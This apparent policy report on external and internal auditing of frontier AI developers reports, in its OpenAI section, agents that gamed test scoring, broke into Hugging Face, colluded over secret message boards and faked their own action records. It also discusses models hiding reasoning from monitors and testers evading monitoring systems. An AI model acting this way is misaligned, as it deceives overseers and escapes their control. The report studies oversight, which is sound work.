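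The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the factory hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Six months after the last audit, the factories also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations.

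Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in who audits whom (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*).

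### What could carry over to AI

Frontier AI auditing would have perhaps five or six clients and only a few qualified auditors, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and about 40 audit firms.

Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to AI developers, since collecting money from six rich companies is simpler than collecting it from hundreds of small ones. A flat fee would be harder to set, because every factory needed much the same readings, while an audit of one AI product costs far less than an audit of a whole company. The fund would therefore need a price for each depth of audit. It would also have to pay auditors enough to do the work, which Gujarat's factories had not done.

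Random assignment would lose much of its value with so few auditors. If there were four, and one had sold consulting services to the developer while another was busy, the draw would be between two. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. An auditor would need that time with an AI developer, so an outside body could assign one for, say, three years, without a lottery. The developer still couldn't dismiss the auditor or offer it a renewal, which is probably what matters most. One drawback, Scholl points out, is that verifiers that receive clients automatically have less reason to compete by improving their methods.

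The unannounced re-checks are the most useful part for AI, but they would need a different design. If there were six audits a year and a regulator re-checked one in five, most auditors would go a year without any check. The regulator could instead have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit. If an auditor had faked ten tests, the second team would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of them. In the running example, the team would pull the logs for 12 of the auditor's 60 alerts and check when a person had reviewed each one. Gujarat's re-checkers never audited the same kind of factory, so they had no business to lose. CAISI or a university might play that role in AI.

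Re-checks work only where there is a right answer. A second team can confirm how long a review took, or repeat a test on a saved copy of the model. But honest experts might disagree about whether one day is fast enough, so a second team can't confirm that in the same way. The accuracy bonus has the same limit, and it could also lead auditors to focus on whatever the bonus measured. Dividing four auditors into accuracy groups wouldn't mean much either. After the financial crisis, plans for a commission that would choose rating agencies for the banks failed partly over how to measure an agency's performance.

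The benefit of honest reports would also depend on the penalties that could follow them. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. The Illinois law's maximum fine of $3 million is small for a company with billions in revenue, so an honest report might do less to change a company's behavior there.

Gujarat's usual audit system was also exceptionally bad, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results. Under Europe's Digital Services Act, auditors whom the platforms chose and paid still gave several of them negative opinions. Changing who pays would therefore probably improve AI audits by much less than 80%. Duflo and colleagues say a good reputation may be worth more to auditors in a concentrated market, but they think, based on American history, that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

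### How many auditors there are

Freedman estimated for NPR that a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models. Most are small:

- METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.
- Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

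Large firms such as Accenture have many more people, but few of their staff specialise in frontier AI. Freedman and Hadfield think that evaluation groups, security companies and audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise between them but lack a system that pays for it. The recent jump in funding partly supports this.

The supply of specialists may not grow as fast. Suppose six developers each need ten technical specialists for four months a year. Spread evenly over the year, that work would fill 20 full-time jobs, which the sector could staff. But if all the audits were due in the same season, the developers would need 60 specialists at once, more than METR's entire staff. The specialists would also have to stop their other research, and some could not audit companies where they used to work or have close friends. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy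 Adelard, told NPR that experts with the right skills will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

A yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois looks feasible by 2028, especially if the state spreads out the due dates, because ordinary auditors can do much of the work of comparing developers' promises with their records. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to judge at least twice a year whether risks are acceptably low, which requires specialists, who are scarce. The bill would have GAO study the market for assessors every year, according to the opinion newsletter amuse on X, which also proposes that verifiers publish their waiting times and that developers be allowed to take their evidence to a new verifier. Easier switching would shorten queues, but it would also help developers leave strict verifiers.

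### What each option leaves for internal audit

Internal audit would have to compensate most if developers kept choosing their own external auditors. The board's audit committee could at least choose the auditor instead of management, and ask the chief audit executive to look for conflicts of interest, such as a consulting contract with another department. Internal auditors could also tell the committee if managers had steered the external auditors away from the new coding tool. But they couldn't tell the public, so a lenient report would still mislead people outside the company who relied on it.

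Licensed verifiers would change what internal audit does. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer two weeks to respond to each report, and internal audit could check that the promised repairs were real before the developer responded. If Scholl is right that verifiers will compete on speed and cost, they will also want to use as many of internal audit's tests as the rules allow, because that is cheaper than running their own, so a weak internal audit team would weaken external verification too.

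If a fund moved external auditors between companies, each new auditor would need to know what its predecessor had found, which repairs had failed and where the records were. The developer's internal auditors, who would stay in place, could explain all this in weeks, but an external auditor who learned about the company only from them might overlook the same problems they do. The fund could reduce that risk by having the old auditor brief the new one directly.

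Government review of the kind Gottheimer proposes would replace the least of internal audit's work. The NSA would look for a few dangerous abilities in the one or two months before a release. Internal audit would still have to check how the company used the model internally before then, whether monitoring covered every product afterwards, and whether the company kept the other promises in its framework. Nobody outside the company would check those things unless a second law also required an external audit.

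## How much outsiders can see, and whether they should work inside the company

An external auditor depends on what the developer lets it see, even where a law requires the audit. Supporters of internal audit argue that employees will always see more. Outside reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025 give some idea of the gap, and both companies are now trying to narrow it by letting outsiders work in their offices.

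### What Anthropic showed METR in 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argues that two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as practice for duties that the company's framework might later impose. Anthropic released two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR.

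METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes METR's access in detail. Over about ten weeks, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of data from behavioural tests of the models, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

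METR also relied on Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's answers.

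METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also had to rely on Anthropic's statement that no whistleblower had reported a relevant breach of the framework.

At least one of Anthropic's answers was probably wrong. The company first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because pressure on its reasoning may teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had to rely on Anthropic to look up the answer. An internal auditor with access to the training records could have checked them directly.

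METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice a model hiding its reasoning. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Anthropic checked the review before publication under a confidentiality agreement and changed nothing. METR also compared the public report with the full one, which readers of the public version could not do, and judged the redactions reasonable.

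The process worked well with a developer that answered honestly and corrected itself. A developer that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so, because nearly all the evidence came from the company and METR had few ways to test it.

### Reviews and break-in tests in 2026

METR has kept reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. For its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public couldn't see and another draft internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that a section on the risks of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR published reviews of two sections of the next risk report in October and November.

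These are mostly adequacy reviews, so in the running example they could miss the three-week backlog.

Some outsiders have also tested safeguards directly. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get around some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Employees of METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, did the same at OpenAI in October and also found new ones. Such tests depend much less on the company's honesty, because an outsider who sends a suspicious message through the new coding tool and sees no alarm has found the gap regardless of what is on the company's product list.

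A wider pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, unlike in some of METR's earlier evaluations, the companies had no right to approve the joint report. But METR warns that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. Many of the tasks were impossible, and AI agents looking for a way to cheat broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

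Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the investigation reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They say they took no payment, though OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of one of its models for the analysis.

OpenAI set the period the investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them about what the agents did and why. The questions left out how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Agents had already used secret message boards during training in May, and OpenAI's own systems remained compromised after 13 July, but the investigators didn't look into either.

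Within those limits, they saw a lot. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and used AI to help read about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the automated scoring of their tests.

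The investigation was supposed to take two days. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 records, covering almost all the agents that had used the board. Each new visit led them to expand and revise their report considerably, so their account would have been less accurate if they had had to stop after two days.

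Wijk and colleagues tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor could test a developer's list of monitored products the same way, by picking 100 customer bills at random and checking whether each product billed was on the list.

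The investigation also raised two problems that auditors in other industries rarely have. The agents had learned to fake parts of their own records, and about 7% of the records contained fakes. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones. Internal and external auditors both rely on logs, so they may first have to check whether an AI system could have altered those logs.

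The three investigators also relied on OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis because there was far too much material for them to read. About 5% of the attackers had been copies of that model. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They could have reduced this risk by using another developer's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

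METR had earlier called for outsiders in such cases to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI the investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack, and its training was outside their remit. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but it had to let them describe the terms of their work. They stated that it had hidden little of importance.

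Three visitors reconstructed a complicated incident in six days, which weakens the claim that only insiders can understand what happens at a developer. But they came weeks after the attack, at OpenAI's invitation, and could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to. An internal audit function with the access that the IIA's standards require could have pursued the questions the visitors had to leave out.

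### Anthropic's pledge and the talks that followed

Embedded evaluators are meant to have an employee's access while working for an outside organisation. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every frontier developer to permanently host a team of them. According to the details quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess model alignment, including how the company trains its models. Amodei wanted them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

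Amodei said Anthropic would give evaluators employee-like access whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The two companies then found it harder to agree on terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

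Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its talks, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

Having management sit in on interviews would weaken external evaluators, because an employee is unlikely to admit to a three-week backlog while a manager is listening. Moving the evaluators inside the company would also weaken them, because people who have seen several developers can tell when one is unusually careless, which internal auditors can't easily do.

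### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may still show them details of model design when enough is at stake, and that it encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

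Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These are better terms than METR had in 2025, when it read what Anthropic sent and waited for answers to its questions. If the evaluators in the running example heard about the backlog, they could presumably look at the review queue themselves.

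METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but have similar rights to publish. The tiers give new evaluators a way to earn trust, but Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator who wants more access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

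Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He sells security services, so he has a financial interest in more of this work, but he is probably right that six people can cover only part of what Anthropic does. METR can't easily send more, because these six are already more than a tenth of its full-time staff.

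### Narrower contracts at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.
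- Transluce, a group that studies AI systems, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire will publish some findings, but judged by whom its work serves, it is closer to a contractor helping the first line than to an external auditor.

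Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against rumours, but Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it has heard to get confirmation, and managers might guess who said it. Employees may be especially careful after OpenAI dismissed three of their colleagues in October. Two of the three blamed their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

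Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens, and can talk to only some of the staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase, so later ones might include that check.

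The table compares the main engagements.

| | Time | What the outsiders can see | What they can't see or do | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR's review of Anthropic's report, 2025** | About ten weeks, from outside | Full report, internal review, some test data, written answers | Verify the computing estimates; it managed only one employee interview | Anthropic checked the review for confidential material |
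| **Hugging Face investigation, 2026** | Six days at OpenAI | About 1,300 agent records, the message board, nine researchers | Run the main model or study its training | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| **METR at Anthropic, from October 2026** | Continuing | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Customer data, privileged material, usually model design | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
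| **Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026** | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Read Slack; talk freely to all staff | Redactions, and a rule on what employees say |

METR's position at Anthropic is the only one that comes close to an internal auditor's, but METR still lacks the right to see everything. Its access depends on an agreement with the company, whereas the IIA's standards have the board guarantee an internal auditor's access.

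### Amodei's proposal for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One would require developers to give embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have. The others include compulsory risk assessments, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

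A legal duty would address the main weakness of the present arrangements, which is that companies can narrow or end them. It would also bind developers that have promised less than Anthropic has. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Amodei's plan would leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and a developer that complied could still face lawsuits for carelessness.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would do them and who would decide whether an assessment is good enough. He sees embedded evaluators as part of an answer. He also thinks a developer acting in bad faith could satisfy the letter of a law requiring such audits. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own policy. An evaluator checking compliance would need to know which of the two the staff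 follow.

Mowshowitz also argues that neither company has delivered full employee-like access, because even a developer with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets to protect. A law would have to specify which secrets evaluators may see. If it left that decision to each developer, "employee-like" could mean six people with almost full access at one company and a six-week project at another.

### Growing close to the host

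Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks, though according to Clubic the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and have a legal right to be there. Krell points out that there are also far more of them. Experience with bank examiners is still the best available evidence on whether people can supervise an organisation while working inside it every day.

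Government bank examiners have a mixed record. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Examiners at Wells Fargo also failed to act on a clear warning. The OCC's 2017 review of its own work found that they had known since January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff cheating on sales incentives, and found no record that they had investigated the cause. The bank's internal auditors also knew about the problem for years and failed to act on it.

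Other research suggests that close supervision helps. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar banks, some of which received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and didn't grow more slowly. But the study didn't measure where supervisors worked, so it can't show whether working inside a bank makes them too friendly to it.

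Embedded evaluators may be more likely than bank examiners to grow close to the company they examine, because their field is small and some may hope to work for the developer. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. It would also help to ban evaluators from joining the developer for a year after their evaluation work ends, as American law does for senior bank examiners.

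Rotating the evaluators would also help, but qualified people are scarce. Someone who stays outside the company could review the team's conclusions, but Anthropic's secrecy rules make this difficult, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These rules protect trade secrets, but they also exclude the colleagues most likely to notice if the team became too lenient. One or two senior people at METR could perhaps sign the same confidentiality agreements and read the drafts without working at Anthropic.

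The extra access seems worth the risk that evaluators working inside the company will become too friendly with it, at least while the alternative is a visit of a few days on terms the company sets. Even if they do, they still work for an organization that doesn't sell AI models, and they have a right to publish that internal auditors lack. The yearly external auditor, who isn't in the building every day, can also check whether the evaluators have been avoiding difficult subjects.

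### Dividing the work with internal audit

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with evaluators deal mainly with access, confidentiality and publication. It is unclear whether either company has decided how to divide the work between the evaluators and internal audit. If they don't divide it, both teams might test the same well-known safeguards and question the same busy engineers, while neither examines a new coding tool.

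With only six people, the evaluators should probably concentrate on whether the company keeps its published promises, describes its risks accurately and reports its incidents, because these are what outsiders most need to rely on. Internal audit can cover everything else that could go wrong, including failures of controls the company has never promised anyone. In the running example, the evaluators could add to internal audit's monthly checks by choosing one release without warning, attending the meeting that approves it, and following it until they see a test message set off an alarm.

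Evaluators could use the results of internal audit's routine tests after repeating some of them, as financial auditors do. They should also check that internal audit's plan covers the biggest risks, which Wells Fargo's plan failed to do.

Internal audit could check that the company keeps its agreement with outside evaluators. It could record every request for documents or interviews, how long the company took to answer, and who refused, then report the pattern to the board. Directors might otherwise never learn that managers had been slow to cooperate. But internal audit shouldn't decide what evaluators may see, because it would then be controlling people who are supposed to check its work.

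Evaluators also should not design the safeguards they assess. If METR's team found that the monitoring system missed the coding tool, it could explain the gap and suggest what a good repair would achieve. The engineers should choose the repair, and internal audit should test it first. Internal audit's follow-up will matter even more at OpenAI, because Apollo's team is due to leave after four months, possibly before the company has fixed the problems the team found.

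## Who should see what internal audit finds

Internal auditors can follow up on a problem long after outside evaluators have left, but outsiders learn what the auditors found only if the company shares it. Companies often object to sharing these findings, arguing that people write less honestly when they expect a regulator or a hostile lawyer to read what they write.

### Fewer admissions or a blind outsider

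Suppose internal auditors at the developer in the running example find the three-week backlog of human reviews and a March email in which a vice president refused to hire more reviewers. A report for the board should include the email, because directors need to know why the backlog grew. If the Illinois attorney general could read the same report, the vice president might press the auditors to leave the email out. Staff might answer questions only by phone, and "three weeks late" might become "an opportunity to improve timeliness", so the directors would learn less too.

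An external auditor who can't read internal findings has to rediscover every problem and will miss some. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports on a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. An external auditor who had seen that exchange would have known to check how OpenAI monitored its models during tests.

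Some loss of candour may be worth accepting if outside readers make managers fix more of the problems auditors record. Suppose internal audit records 30 problems a year when only the company reads its reports, and managers fix 60% of them, or 18. If managers fixed 90% once outsiders were reading, the company would fix at least as many problems as long as the auditors recorded at least 20, a third fewer than before. These figures are invented. The findings most likely to disappear are also the embarrassing ones, which may be the most dangerous.

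### What the medical device regulator changed

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, accepted the candour argument for decades. In a guide for its inspectors, FDA (2007) explained that it wanted companies to do "candid and meaningful" audits. Inspectors on routine visits would therefore not read or copy reports of audits done under a company's written quality assurance programme. They could ask the company to certify that it had done the audits and corrected the problems. They could still get the reports in litigation or with a warrant, and they could always see records of investigations into product failures.

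The FDA ended this exemption for device makers in a rule that took effect on 2 February 2026. In *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), it turned down many requests to keep the exemption. Several commenters had argued that without it, audit reports and management reviews would become less complete or less useful.

FDA refused mainly because it wanted to bring American rules into line with the international standard for device makers' quality systems. It also argued that companies already had to show these reports to foreign regulators and to the private bodies that audit on regulators' behalf. It didn't expect much extra work, since companies keep the records anyway. It added that inspectors could already see much of the underlying information, such as complaints and the fixes made after an audit.

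FDA didn't directly answer the point about candour, though the comparison with other countries partly answers it. Companies that sell in both Europe and the United States have long written their audit reports knowing that an outsider would read them. American bank examiners also read internal audit reports, and banks still produce them. But neither example shows how frank the reports are. At Wells Fargo, the auditors' private conclusions were harsher than what they told the board.

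Early experience doesn't settle the matter. *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that FDA had done just over 100 inspections under the new rule by 6 May 2026. An FDA official said at a conference that inspectors need a reason to open internal audit files, such as violations in how the company manages risk. A lawyer for Johnson & Johnson said at the same conference that the company had trained its staff on the change and was being "more careful" about the language in internal audits, so that the context was accurate. That could mean fewer exaggerations or fewer admissions. Another lawyer thought it was too early to know.

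Better evidence may come later, because the new rule covers only devices, while the 2007 guide covers all the industries FDA regulates. If the companies share the numbers, researchers could compare how many problems internal audits record at device makers and drug makers before and after February 2026.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

To encourage disclosure, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since 1995 reduced penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. Under the current version of the policy, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a company must normally report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. It must also take steps to prevent a recurrence. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

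A company that meets all the conditions pays no penalty based on the seriousness of the violation, though EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. If the company found the violation by chance instead of through an audit or a similar system, EPA reduces that penalty by 75%. EPA promises not to ask for audit reports routinely, but it can demand them if it has independent reason to suspect a violation.

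Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that disclosed violations under the policy went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. EPA inspected these facilities less often, and their improvement suggests that this was justified. This is the best evidence that self-reporting can be a sign of real effort, although companies choose whether to disclose, and those that do may have been about to improve anyway.

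Other studies are less encouraging. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor, and more often concerned missing paperwork than pollution. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found no significant long-term effect of environmental audits on how well Michigan factories followed hazardous waste rules.

Enforcement also seems to matter a lot to whether companies report and police themselves. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement. In a 2010 study of plants subject to the Clean Air Act, they found that companies were more likely to keep promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and less likely to when they had a poor compliance record.

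An AI regulator could copy the policy fairly easily. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act set maximum penalties, which leaves room to seek a smaller penalty when a developer reports its own backlog and clears it. But a discount is attractive only if the developer expects someone to find the problem even if it stays silent. Without regular inspections of AI developers, a discount alone would probably lead them to report small violations but few serious ones.

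### Reviews that go through the lawyers

A company can also keep an internal review from outsiders by having its lawyers run it. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to what employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation. A related rule protects documents that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

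The interview notes and the memo explaining the vice president's decision could be privileged if the developer's top lawyer ordered the review of the backlog. The logs and the March email would not become privileged just because a lawyer had collected them. An external auditor could still measure how late the reviews were, but might never see the company's explanation.

Involving a lawyer doesn't always let a company withhold an internal review. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root could withhold an internal fraud investigation because obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes. But in 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. A routine internal audit for the board looks more like the Capital One report.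 Companies can most easily withhold reviews of serious incidents, which outsiders have the most reason to read.

The laws' access clauses don't clearly solve this. In the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the clauses that give auditors and verifiers access don't mention privilege. American courts are generally reluctant to read a law as removing privilege unless it clearly does so, and a developer could argue in Illinois too that the law doesn't clearly remove it. Under the FRONTIER Act, readers of a licensed verifier's report would at least learn that something was missing.

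Voluntary agreements have the same gap. Reuters reports that METR's team at Anthropic can't see privileged information, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists it among the things METR may have to redact. The difference matters because an evaluator who can read a privileged review but not quote it can still take it into account.

Developers also have a legitimate reason to refuse. A company that voluntarily shows a privileged report to an outsider usually loses the attorney-client privilege, so people suing it could then demand the report. The protection for documents prepared for litigation is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a company had not lost this protection by showing a document to its financial auditor.

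Congress has solved this problem for banks, which can give privileged material to their federal regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else. A law on AI audits could let developers share privileged material with external auditors and verifiers on the same terms. It could also require developers to run routine internal audits without lawyers directing them, so that privilege would protect legal advice about a backlog but not the finding that it exists.

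### The dismissals at OpenAI

Internal auditors learn much of what they know through conversations, and outside evaluators need such conversations too. A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily a company can discourage these conversations, intentionally or not.

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the events before the dismissals. A news site reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist and one of the three outside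 investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

The former employees say the reasons they heard were pretexts:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation. He says the company told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong.
- Balesni says he heard that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).
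- Wang says the company's reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies having leaked any to the news site.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full, refers to a breach beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work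 with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). It also said that using Signal was not approved but not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not object to Wang's access to the mailbox itself.

OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks trade secrets, and privacy can limit what it says about former staff. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the three asking OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess".

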